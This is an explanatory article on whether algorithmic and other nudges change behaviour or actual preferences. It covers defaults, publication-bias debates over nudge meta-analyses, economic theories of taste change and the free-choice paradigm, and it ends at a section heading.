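# Algorithmic nudging and preference change

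## What is a nudge, and how does it change behaviour?

Nudging is the practice of steering people's choices by changing how options are presented while leaving every option open. A school cafeteria nudges its students when it moves fruit to the front of the counter, and a video app nudges its viewers when it starts the next clip automatically. As a result, more students take fruit and more viewers stay for another clip. Whether these nudges also change what people want is a separate and harder question. A student who takes an apple every day for a year may come to like apples, or may still like cake better. Someone who watches clips until midnight may wish the app had stopped, or may have developed a taste for them. These cases look the same from the outside but call for different judgements, especially when software arranges the options continuously and separately for each person.

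The term comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2022) quotes the book's definition, in which a nudge "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without forbidding any option or changing economic incentives by much. A ban on cake is not a nudge because it removes an option, and a steep tax on cake is not one because it changes the price too much. Choice architecture is the way options are presented to people, including their order, labels and defaults. A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Autoplay on a video app, for example, changes the default from stopping at the end of a clip to continuing to watch.

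Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging as libertarian paternalism, which Bovens (2008) examines in *The Ethics of Nudge* using the examples of a cafeteria and a pension scheme. Nudging is paternalist because the designer steers people towards what is supposedly better for them, and libertarian because anyone can decline. Venema, Kroese and colleagues (2020) stress in *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* that, in the theory, nudges should also serve goals people already hold. A prompt to take the stairs, for example, should work on someone who thinks they ought to be more active, but not on someone with a walking disability. The psychology does not depend on the designer's good intentions, so autoplay works the same way whether it serves the viewer or the app's advertising revenue.

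A recommender system, the software behind most video and social media feeds, uses a user's past behaviour to predict how they will respond to each item, such as whether they will click or how long they will watch. It selects and orders items by those predictions, then uses the user's response as data for the next round. The options are therefore arranged for each user individually. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word hypernudge for this kind of personal, continually updated nudging.

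### The mechanisms

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of options, such as how good cake seems compared with an apple. Choices reflect preferences imperfectly because they also depend on how much effort each option takes, which options the person notices and what the person believes about them. A nudge can change behaviour through any of these factors without changing the preference. Bovens lists four obstacles that nudges commonly get around: ignorance of the best way to reach a goal, inertia, weakness of will, and queasiness, as when people have no objection to donating their organs after death but would rather not think about it. In these cases, the nudge brings people's behaviour closer to what they already wanted. Bovens also describes nudges towards acts that people do not believe are in their own interest, such as giving to charity.

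**Defaults.** At least three mechanisms lead people to keep a default, and one is that doing so saves effort. Venema and colleagues describe a study in which switching the printer default from single-sided to double-sided cut paper use by 15 percent. All the participants knew that double-sided printing was better for the environment, but more than half had no clear preference. People who do not much care about a setting leave it alone, so a default can change what they do without changing their beliefs or evaluations. Parmer suggests that many people follow a simple rule: if you cannot make an informed decision with the information you have, do nothing.

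Another mechanism is implied endorsement, which acts on belief: people may read a default as a recommendation from someone who knows more. *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) reviews experiments in which students made a hypothetical choice of elective courses, with some courses preselected. The default had more effect when the students learned that the university administration had set it. Saved effort cannot explain that difference, since switching took the same effort in both conditions.

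Defaults can also change how people evaluate options by setting a new reference point. People find it harder to give up something they have than to forgo something they never had, a tendency called the endowment effect. Thaler and Sunstein's pension example, Save More Tomorrow, uses this tendency by asking employees to commit next year's raise to their pension fund. Bovens notes that employees agree to this much more readily before the raise appears in their pay than after, partly because of the endowment effect and partly because willpower comes more easily when the sacrifice is in the future. A default can use the same tendency if people treat the preselected option as something they already have, so that switching feels like giving it up. They then weigh the options differently, at least when choosing, but it is doubtful that this counts as a change of preference, since the weighting reverses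 when the starting point does.

According to the Utrecht review, extra time to decide does not by itself weaken a default, but prompting people to list the other option's advantages can eliminate the default's effect. This suggests that defaults also influence which considerations come to mind.

**Order and salience** act on attention. Students tend to pick food that comes early in the line and at eye level. Parmer hypothesizes that people in a cafeteria satisfice, meaning that they take the first option that is good enough. On this account, someone who prefers chocolate cake to apples will still take an apple if it comes first and is tasty enough. They still prefer cake afterwards, because they never compared the two. The order of candidates on a ballot also has a small but well-documented effect across whole populations. These nudges fail when people are not really looking. In a study that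 de Ridder and colleagues cite, supermarkets moved whole-wheat bread to a more convenient place on the display and sales did not change, presumably because shoppers bought the loaf they always bought. A feed leaves less room for such routines, because it draws on thousands of candidate videos and their order nearly determines which ones a person sees.

**Social norms.** A hotel that tells guests how many previous guests reused their towels gives them information and also applies a little pressure. Psychologists have long distinguished two motives for conforming, the wish to be right and the wish to be liked. The first works through belief, since other people's choices are evidence about which option is good. The second works through the person's surroundings, since going along now brings approval. Neither requires the person to evaluate the options themselves differently, though they might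 later do so if they come to hold the norm as their own. Venema and colleagues cite a workplace study that suggests a message alone can do little against an existing habit. Information about coworkers' pension saving raised contributions among employees who were already contributing a small amount, but had no effect on those who had not enrolled.

**Reminders.** A reminder acts on attention and memory, and it requires that the person already has a goal to be reminded of. Venema and colleagues describe a field experiment in a butcher's shop where customers could take free snacks in a room that smelled of grilled chicken. On some days a poster on the door advertised a recipe for a "slim dish". Customers who were trying to restrain their eating ate significantly less on those days. The poster reminded them of a goal they already had while the smell of chicken tempted them to eat.

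**Added friction.** Small obstacles make a choice take more effort, as when a researcher puts tongs by the snacks so that people cannot grab a handful. Even slight friction seems to work well compared with other nudges. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an earlier meta-analysis of healthy-eating interventions in which changes to physical ease, such as making healthy food easier to reach, had larger effects than nutrition labels or attractive graphics. Friction that keeps people from something they want, such as a cancellation process with nine screens, is usually called "sludge". By definition, friction is no longer a nudge if it makes an option substantially harder to choose. Autoplay removes friction from continuing and adds a little to stopping, so it combines this mechanism with a default.

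Of these mechanisms, only the reference point directly affects how people evaluate their options. The others could affect preferences indirectly, through what people experience after they choose.

The evidence that de Ridder and colleagues review does not fit the common claim that nudging works on fast, automatic thinking and therefore only when people are unaware of it. In most of the studies, nudges worked no better on people under mental load or low in self-control than on people in the control condition. Telling people about a nudge did not weaken it much either, and in one study twice as many participants kept a preselected option after learning that a nudge was in place. These disclosure studies mostly tested defaults, and many used hypothetical choices with nothing at stake, so they are weaker evidence about settings where people have a reason to resist.

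### Do firm preferences blunt a nudge?

If most nudges work around preferences, they should have little effect on people who know what they want, as De Ridder and colleagues argue. They cite a default that sent part of people's tax refunds into a savings account, which had no effect on people who already planned to spend the money. In another study, a default in favour of "green" products raised acceptance most among people with strong environmental attitudes, who were also less likely to accept a default that was not green. In a third, thirst and concern for health predicted what size of soda people chose, whether or not the researchers had arranged the cups to favour the small one. By contrast, a default to reuse towels had much less effect on guests who cared a great deal about the environment, because they intended to reuse them anyway.

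The reviewers propose that a nudge's effect follows an inverted U as preferences range from strongly against the nudged option to strongly for it. People strongly against the option ignore the nudge, people strongly for it do not need the nudge, and people who are ambivalent or indifferent move most. The reviewers offer this as a hypothesis for later studies, and the evidence supports little more than that. In the tax refund and bread studies, researchers used preferences only afterwards, to explain a null result. Most of the research also concerns mild and uncontroversial behaviour, such as eating healthily or reducing plastic waste.

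Venema and colleagues tested the middle of the curve directly in two experiments. In the first, 255 online workers sorted coloured squares into green and blue. For seven ambiguous colours, some participants saw a bar graph showing that most previous participants had supposedly chosen green, while others saw one showing the same for blue. About half of the people shown a graph did not notice it, and the effect was not statistically significant with everyone included. When the researchers excluded those who had missed the graph, participants in the green condition chose green 74 percent of the time, against 57 percent in the control group, while the blue graph had no significant effect. These results are weak support, partly because the exclusion removed inattentive people from the nudged groups but not from the control group, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

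The second experiment tested a choice people care about, whether to choose meat. Ninety-seven meat-eaters, most of them young women on or near a university campus, accepted or rejected 100 supermarket products, then another 100 closely matched products with a bar graph beside each. For every meat product, the graph showed that 82 percent of earlier participants had rejected it. Overall, the graph made no significant difference. Participants chose 30.7 percent of the meat products without it and 28.1 percent with it. But those who had reported more conflict about eating meat cut back more, as the hypothesis predicts. These participants were also choosing less meat overall, so the graph may have moved them towards an option they already favoured. The researchers also tracked mouse movements as a measure of hesitation and found straighter paths to the answer when the graph was present. Every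 participant saw the products with graphs second, however, so practice could have produced the same result.

In *Scaling Nudges* (2022, last revised 2025), Saccardo, Dai and colleagues analysed 123 randomised trials covering more than 20 million people, together with two trials of their own that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination among 187,134 and 149,720 people. Nudges had smaller effects on people with a low prior propensity to take the encouraged action than on people with a moderately high one. Propensity is a cruder measure than preference, since someone may want a vaccine but be unlikely to get one because the clinic is far away. Still, the finding matches the left-hand side of the inverted U, and it comes from far larger samples than the laboratory studies used.

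The Utrecht review's summary, that people cannot be nudged into something they do not want, is nevertheless too strong. The same review describes a field study of electricity contracts in which the default led poorer households to pay more for their power than they would have wanted to. Those households had a preference but plausibly lacked the time or information to act on it. The study is also a clear example of a nudge changing behaviour without changing the preference.

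### How large are the effects?

The figure most often quoted comes from Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, a meta-analysis that pooled 447 effects from 212 publications. They found an average of *d* = 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average outcomes of two groups, divided by the standard deviation of that outcome. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 puts the average nudged person above roughly two thirds of the people in the comparison group. The paper called this a small to medium effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whose reaction Collins (2022), in *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, quotes, called it "huge" and implausible for such light interventions. (Gelman was responding to a slightly higher initial figure of 0.45.)

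Mertens and colleagues themselves reported moderate publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive and statistically significant results to be published more often than others. This bias inflates average effects most when studies are small, because a small study reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large. A literature of small, significant studies will therefore consist largely of overestimates. One sign of publication bias is that effects are larger in less precise studies.

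Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the bias severe and reanalysed the same data. They averaged across many statistical models, giving most weight to those that predicted the data best. Some models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and others estimate how effects shrink as studies become more precise. The overall average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The analysis could not account for some studies contributing several results, so they repeated it with only the most precise estimate from each study. The table shows both sets of results for the three types of nudge in the original data: information, such as norm messages and labels; structure, such as defaults and changes in effort; and assistance, such as reminders.

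| Type of nudge | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected *d* (95% interval) | Corrected *d*, most precise estimate from each study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

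These results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. For information and assistance, the data favour an average effect of zero by at least eight to one. For structure, and for all nudges together, they favour neither conclusion in the first version and a real effect by about three to one in the second. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data and obtained averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They put more weight on how much the effects vary. If publication bias is severe, 95 percent of the effects in the literature would lie within a full standard deviation either side of an average of 0.08, so some nudges could be very effective and others could backfire. They name defaults as one of the few kinds of nudge that can reasonably be expected to have a large and consistent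 effect.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises how the correction models treat that spread. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, but 91 percent of the published estimates are positive. If a model places the centre of the curve near zero, it implies many negative effects that nobody published. The data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. The published results cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, so the near-zero average depends partly on the assumption of symmetry.

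This is a fair objection to the headline estimate of zero, but the alternative figures in the same critique need more care. It reports that the true effects in the predicted direction average 0.26 in one of the models and 0.44 in another. However, the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has an average of about 0.8 times the curve's standard deviation. The two models have standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.5, so these averages would be about 0.24 and 0.40 even if nudges backfired as often as they succeeded. A separate analysis in the critique is more informative. It drops the bell curve, uses only the positive results, and estimates that about 6 percent of the significant ones are false positives, with an interval from 2 to 25 percent. On that evidence, many individual nudges do work, whatever the average effect may be.

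The broadest synthesis so far, by Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), combines 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review article, reports its pooled effect as 0.27. One correction for publication bias gives 0.29, while another, which adjusts for the tendency of small studies to show large effects, gives 0.004. The large number of studies has not settled how well nudges work, because flaws in the underlying reviews carry over into the synthesis. Only three of those reviews were preregistered, and nearly all of the variation between them reflects real differences rather than chance.

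### The record of the nudge units

A better way to avoid publication bias is to analyse a complete set of trials, including unpublished ones. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the complete records of two American nudge units, teams that test behavioural interventions for government. One works with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. The sample includes 126 randomised trials with over 23 million people. The trials typically compared a redesigned letter or email with the standard one or with no message. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by 1.4 percentage points, an 8.0 percent increase over the control group. In comparable trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 percentage points, or 33.4 percent.

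The 2020 working paper *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos) shows where much of the gap comes from. The typical academic nudge had 484 participants in the treatment group, enough to reliably detect only effects of 6.3 percentage points or more. The typical nudge-unit treatment had 10,006 and could detect effects of 0.8 points. The paper estimates that academic trials without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. The final version attributes about 70 percent of the gap to this selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges. Academics more often worked face to face or changed the design of the choice, while the government units sent letters. The involvement of academic researchers in a trial made no visible difference.

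The 1.4-point figure is probably the most trustworthy average available, but only for a narrow class of nudges that includes reminders, simpler wording and norm messages. DellaVigna and Linos excluded the one trial that changed a default, and they note that institutional constraints largely kept the nudge units from trying others. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a default such as autoplay.

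Estimates also depend on how researchers measure the outcome. Saccardo and colleagues found smaller effects in trials with broad outcome measures than in those with narrow ones, which they attribute to substitution. A message inviting people to book a vaccination at one clinic looks more effective if researchers count bookings at that clinic than if they count vaccinations anywhere, because some of those people would have gone to a pharmacy anyway. Standardising effect sizes can also distort them. The largest effect in the Mertens data, a *d* of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. As Replication Index explains, many customers finished their plates and so received identical scores, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated *d*. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the same study gives a *d* of about 0.80.

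Some critics conclude that these studies should not be averaged at all. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), one of a series of posts on the blog Data Colada, argues that such averages mix results that have no common scale. That may go too far for policy, since a government with a hundred letters to redesign can use the 1.4-point average. But the criticism is right about mechanisms, because a default that works by saving effort and a norm message that works by informing people have no shared effect to estimate. A better average also wouldn't show whether nudges change what people want. The nudge-unit trials record whether someone enrolled, paid or turned up, and people can do any of those things without their preferences changing.

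## What would count as changing a preference?

Economists commonly infer preferences from choices. A student who takes cake when apples are on the same counter has a revealed preference for cake. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, though most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). If moving the apples to the front of the counter leads students to choose differently from the same options, then on Samuelson's definition their preferences either changed or were never consistent. His definition cannot describe a student who takes the nearest apple but still prefers cake, so asking whether nudges change preferences only makes sense if a preference is a state of mind.

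### Kinds of preference

A person's revealed preferences can reverse even when their evaluations stay the same. The encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest. She declines an apple when it is the only fruit in the basket, but takes it when there is also an orange. Her choice between an apple and nothing has reversed, although in both cases she likes apples and dislikes taking the last piece of fruit.

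The same behaviour also fits more than one set of preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal proof that, without normative assumptions, an observer cannot learn both what people prefer and how rational they are from behaviour alone. For example, a record of someone watching clips until midnight is the same whether or not they wanted to stop. Asking people helps, but their answers depend on the wording of the question and are not always honest.

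Some theories of welfare instead use a person's considered evaluation, which is what they would prefer after calm deliberation, with all the relevant information and no mistakes in reasoning. This is hard to work out for any given person. Franklin and colleagues add that the standard is not neutral, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones.

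Both approaches assume that a preference exists before anyone looks for it. Other writers argue that people often construct a preference while they are answering or choosing, so how a question is asked helps shape it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) builds this idea into a benchmark for AI shopping agents. The users in its model form an opinion about a product feature, such as sleeve length, as soon as a single action by the agent brings it up, and the opinion then lasts. The paper acknowledges that real people may need several examples and may change their minds.

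If a shopper had no view about sleeves, a default of long sleeves may create a preference, but it does not replace one. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps in a person's ranking that can be filled in only one way from gaps that could be filled in several. A person filling the first kind discovers what they like, but whoever arranges the choice may settle how the second kind is filled.

It is easy to mistake discovering a taste for changing it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who infer their tastes from what they have consumed, so anyone who controls their exposure also affects what they can learn. They learn most by trying goods one at a time, because when two goods always come together, it is hard to tell which one was enjoyable. Someone who starts buying mangoes after a month of free ones may have only found out that they would always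 have liked mangoes, in which case their belief about their taste has changed but the taste itself hasn't.

People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who have racist instincts and wish they didn't. They also discuss preferences about the process. For example, someone might be glad to enjoy opera and still object to having acquired the taste through subliminal messages. We can use meta-preferences to help judge whether a change is welcome, but not to establish that a change has happened.

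### Tastes and beliefs

Suppose someone stops ordering salad after reading that the lettuce may be contaminated. In standard decision theory, the value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let a safe salad be worth 6 to this person, a contaminated one −20, and soup 4. If the chance of contamination is 1 percent, the salad is worth 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 20 = 5.74, and the person orders salad. If the chance rises to 20 percent, the salad is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8, and the person orders soup. The person now ranks soup above salad, but the value of each outcome has not changed.

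Philosophers distinguish preferences that rest on beliefs and other preferences from fundamental ones, which rest on no further preference. Only a change in a fundamental preference is a change of taste in the strict sense. The same news can cause either kind of change. Suppose two customers stop eating salad after a health authority issues a warning about lettuce. When the authority withdraws the warning, one goes back to salad, but the other now finds lettuce disgusting and still avoids it. The second customer's dislike no longer depends on the belief that caused it. A useful check is therefore whether the preference disappears once the person no longer holds the belief.

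The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that any preference is free of beliefs, since even a taste for one flavour of ice cream over another depends on what a person believes about the two. This is probably right, but it barely weakens the check. Researchers only need to hold information constant and see whether the evaluation still differs, even if new information could alter any preference.

Preferences can also change without reversing. In a formal model by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a person can gain or lose an option, or a comparison between two options, and the rest of the ranking then adjusts as little as possible. A feed that introduces someone to Mongolian throat singing has added an option. If they come to rank it above their old favourites, they have also gained new comparisons, but the order of the old favourites may stay the same.

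### Fixed tastes or endogenous preferences?

Economists have long disagreed about whether they need changes of taste to explain behaviour. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar across people, and explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They knew the proposal could not be proved directly and wanted it judged by how much it explained. They applied it to cases that look like obvious changes of taste.

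The more good music people hear, the more they seem to want. On Stigler and Becker's account, people want music appreciation rather than hours of listening for their own sake. They produce this appreciation from listening time and accumulated skill, or "consumption capital". A beginner might need two hours to get as much appreciation as a practised listener gets in one. Practice therefore lowers the "shadow price" of appreciation, meaning the resources the listener needs to produce a given amount, and people consume more of it as that price falls, even though their taste for it stays the same.

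Heroin works the other way round in their model. Each use reduces the capital from which the user produces euphoria, so euphoria becomes more expensive and the user ends up with less of it. But if the demand for euphoria responds little enough to its price, the user takes more and more heroin to get it. Stigler and Becker conclude that price-insensitive demand causes addiction, whereas people usually assume that addiction makes demand insensitive to price. Measuring how sensitive people were to price before they became heavy users would therefore help test the theory.

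The main weakness of the approach is that it can fit almost any evidence. Whenever someone's choices change after an experience, an economist can posit a form of capital that the experience built up or ran down. Bradley objects that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Heroin is also a difficult example for the theory, because it acts on the brain, and preferences presumably depend on the brain. The dispute is partly about description. Stigler and Becker note that one could equally say that the marginal utility of time spent on music rises with exposure. The practised listener values an hour at the opera more than before, compared with an hour of television, and most people would call that an acquired taste.

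Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argues instead that markets, firms and other economic institutions shape what people value through the tasks they set, the people they bring together, the norms they support and the way children grow up. Such preferences are endogenous, meaning that they depend on the institutions or influences they are supposed to explain or assess. On his account, a theory that takes preferences as given will mispredict the effects of a new policy and have no fixed standard for evaluating it. Bisin and Verdier (2023) survey the many models of this kind that economists have since built. In one, from *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, people's attitudes to risk depend on how much market risk they have been exposed to.

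Bowles defines preferences broadly, as the attributes of a person that, together with their beliefs and capacities, explain their actions. These include values, habits, addictions and even how a person frames a situation. This definition makes preference change easier to find, because a frame can vanish as soon as the presentation changes. Bowles also gives a stricter test. Incentives and constraints explain how people behave inside an institution, but if the institution has changed their preferences, those preferences should also explain how they behave in other situations.

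Bowles cites an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke in which people worked on different sets of tasks for less than four hours. The tasks never mentioned family or society, yet the participants' attitudes to both changed. This is the right kind of evidence, since skill at a task does not obviously make a view about family life easier to hold. But a change seen over a few hours may not last, and the experiment measured reported attitudes rather than behaviour. Bowles concedes that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic.

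The two accounts make different predictions if their supporters commit to them in advance. Suppose that people who have worked for years in a cooperative later share more money with anonymous strangers, where reputation and workplace skills are useless. Bowles's account predicts this if the cooperative has changed its members' values. Stigler and Becker would have to posit a general capital for enjoying generosity and specify what else it should affect. Long records of choices might also help. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) proves, within its own model, that when preferences evolve in response to past choices, they can produce patterns of choice that cannot arise when preferences change for outside reasons. Some patterns would therefore rule out the simpler explanation, that preferences changed for outside reasons, although many others fit both.

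### Choosing an outlook

People sometimes change their preferences on purpose, as when they take up a religion or decide to become the kind of person who enjoys running. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model this as a choice between worldviews that assign different values to the same experiences. A person's worldview also determines what they do, so they cannot adopt a new one and keep their old behaviour if the new one favours something else.

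Let *a* be the current outlook, *a′* a possible new one, and *z*(*a′*) the action that a person with the new outlook would take. *U*(*a*, *x*) is the value of action *x* as judged by outlook *a*. In the simplest case, the person picks the *a′* that maximises

(1 − *L*) · *U*(*a′*, *z*(*a′*)) + *L* · *U*(*a*, *z*(*a′*)).

The first term is how good the new life will seem to the person once they are living it, and the second is how good it seems to them now. *L* is the weight on the current outlook, so people with a low *L* have what Bernheim and colleagues call high mindset flexibility.

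A meat-eater might consider becoming vegetarian. Keeping the current outlook and eating meat is worth 10. Adopting the new outlook and eating vegetarian food is worth 14 by the new outlook and 4 by the old one. If *L* is the weight given to the old outlook, switching is worth 14(1 − *L*) + 4*L*, or 14 − 10*L*, which is more than 10 when *L* is below 0.4. A person with an *L* of 0.2 therefore converts, and one with an *L* of 0.6 keeps eating meat, although both would be more satisfied as vegetarians.

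The example also shows that changing people's surroundings can change their preferences, even though the two changes are distinct. If a better canteen raises the value of vegetarian food to 15 as judged by the new outlook and 7 as judged by the old one, switching is worth 15 − 8*L*, and anyone with an *L* below 0.625 converts. For people with an *L* between 0.4 and 0.625, the better canteen has changed both what they eat and their outlook.

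In the full model, people choose again in every period and cannot bind their later selves. In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues work out a case with two actions in which one outlook makes people happier whatever they do. People then tend to move towards that outlook in steps. They first adopt a little of it while behaving as before. This makes the other action seem less objectionable, so the next self adopts more of it, until the behaviour changes too.

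Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people with low flexibility would eventually settle on a single pure outlook. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, disproves this with the counterexample of a person whose outlook is half vegetarian and half carnivore. Each pure outlook values its own diet at 1, the opposite diet at −3 and a mixed diet at 0. From the halfway position, either pure diet is worth (1 − 3)/2 = −1. If the person gives weight *L* to their current outlook and 1 − *L* to the new one, converting is worth (1 − *L*) − *L* = 1 − 2*L*, while the mixed diet is worth 0. When *L* is above one half, the person eats the mixed diet permanently, even though either conversion would be free and would make them happier.

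The stalemate depends on the mixed diet having exactly the same value under both pure outlooks. Liu shows that small differences in evaluation can eventually lead people to a pure outlook. The smaller the differences, the more likely people are to keep the mixed diet for any given length of time, and their outlook can shift while they do. In this model at least, preferences can shift for a long time before behaviour changes.

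The theory fits deliberate conversions better than it fits most other changes. Bowles thinks people usually acquire preferences the way they pick up an accent, without choosing to, and this seems closer to how a year of autoplay might change someone's preferences.

### A test for preference change

Franklin and colleagues call for a "Preference Science" that would study such changes directly, through experiments with preference as the main outcome. They sketch a framework in which behaviour, capability and choice architecture influence preference, and preference influences behaviour in turn. The proposal is sensible, but their definition of a preference is too broad for these experiments. It includes any mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking, and it counts beliefs about consequences among the relevant states. On that definition, the customer who avoids contaminated lettuce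 has changed preferences. They also treat it as true by definition that surroundings influence these states, which the experiments should test.

A simple case shows what the experiments would have to measure. Thirty percent of the students in a canteen choose fruit for dessert. The canteen makes fruit the default in its ordering app, and the share rises to 60 percent. A year later the canteen removes the default.

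If the share falls back to 30 percent, the default probably worked only by changing the students' surroundings. Even so, some preferences may have changed. A student who used to rate cake 9 and fruit 3 might now rate fruit 7 and still order cake.

If the share falls only to 45 percent, half of the default's effect has survived. That figure alone isn't enough to conclude that some students have come to prefer fruit. We would need at least a comparison group that never had the default, because a good strawberry season could produce the same number. If the comparison group is still at 30 percent, the remaining 15 points could come from habit, if students tap the fruit button without thinking, or from information, if they learned that the fruit is fresh or took the default as medical advice. They could also come from the effort of switching, if the app saved everyone's last order and changing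 it takes several screens, or from a change in taste.

Four more measurements can help separate these explanations. Researchers can ask students from both groups to rate fruit and cake after tasting them. They can measure willingness to pay by asking how much money a student would need to swap fruit for cake, and carry out real swaps so that the answers have consequences. They can offer the same desserts in a new setting, without the saved order or the familiar button. And they can weigh what students leave on their plates, since students may order fruit and not eat it. The table shows the results expected under each explanation for the group that had the default, compared with the group that did not.

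| Explanation | Liking after tasting | Willingness to pay | Choice in a new setting | Fruit eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Same | Same, if students stop to think | Same, once the usual cues are gone | Higher, but with more left over |
| Information | Same, once both groups have the same facts | Higher, until the other group learns the same facts | Higher, where the facts still apply | Higher |
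| Switching costs | Same | Same | Same | Higher, but with more left over |
| Taste | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |

No single column is decisive. Students may rate fruit highly because they want to look healthy, and their willingness to pay also depends on how much money they have. Habit and switching costs look alike in the table, but the canteen can tell them apart by deleting all saved orders so that everyone has to choose again. Students who kept ordering fruit only because changing a saved order took effort will then order what they want, while those with a habit may keep choosing fruit. Information is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude, because a year of eating fruit teaches people about fruit and about themselves. Researchers could give the comparison group the same facts and plenty of free samples. If its fruit orders quickly rise to 45 percent, the default probably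 helped students discover a taste they would have had anyway. If the gap persists in all four measurements, a change of taste is the best explanation.

The test is harder to run on a feed. The canteen can restore its old ordering screen, but a recommender system that has spent a year learning from a viewer's responses will still select different videos after someone turns autoplay off. If the viewer then watches different things, this may reflect different options rather than a changed preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests comparing the choices people make in a fixed decision context when nobody can observe their preferences directly. For a feed, this would mean occasionally replacing viewers' personal feeds with the same videos in the same order for everyone.

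## Does choosing something make people like it more?

Most nudges change what people choose without directly changing how they evaluate the options. But if choosing something makes people like it more, a nudge could change their preferences too. A student who takes an apple because it comes first in the cafeteria line would then like apples a little more. Psychologists have studied whether choosing affects liking since the 1950s, mostly with choices that nobody was steering.

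### The free-choice experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the standard experiment in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, such as posters or snacks, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected item's goes down. Researchers call this the spreading of alternatives and measure it by subtracting the change in the rejected item's rating from the change in the chosen item's. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) cites studies that reported the effect even in amnesic patients, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys.

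The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who picks one of two equally good holidays gives up the attractions of the other and accepts the drawbacks of their own. They can relieve the discomfort by deciding that their choice was better all along. The theory predicts that ratings of the two options will move further apart after a difficult choice than after an easy one, and experiments usually found this. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts much the same result without assuming any discomfort. Bem proposed that people work out what they like partly by observing what they do, as they would to work out what someone else likes.

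### Chen and Risen's objection

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a person values one poster at 7 and another at 5, but their ratings are noisy and they first give both a 6. The experimenter sees a tie and offers a choice between the two. The person picks the first poster, because they like it more, and later rates the posters 7 and 5. The chosen poster has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, so the experimenter records a spread of (7 − 6) − (5 − 6) = 2, even though the person's preferences stayed the same.

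This method is flawed because participants choose a poster themselves instead of being assigned one at random, and their choice reveals something about their preferences that the first ratings missed. Izuma and Murayama demonstrated this with simulated participants whose preferences never changed. Ratings of the chosen and rejected options still moved apart after difficult choices, but hardly at all after easy ones, because an easy choice adds little information to the first ratings. This flaw therefore produces the same pattern that psychologists had taken as evidence of dissonance.

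Chen and Risen also tested real people, who rated the items twice before choosing between them. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart, even though the choice came too late to cause this.

They also published a theorem stating that, under a few reasonable assumptions, the standard design always produces positive spreading on average when preferences are fixed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem is false. Their counterexample uses items whose first ratings are two points apart. In one of its cases, a person values two items at 1 and 2 but first rates them 0 and 2. If they choose the better item and later rate both accurately, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1, a spread of −1. The average spread over all the cases is also negative.

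The theorem does hold when the two first ratings are identical, as with the posters. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the design is flawed, but argue that decades of positive results remain informative because the bias can go in either direction. However, experimenters usually offer choices between items with similar ratings, and for those items the bias in Alós-Ferrer and Shi's own simulations is positive, which weakens their defense of the old evidence.

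### The corrected experiments

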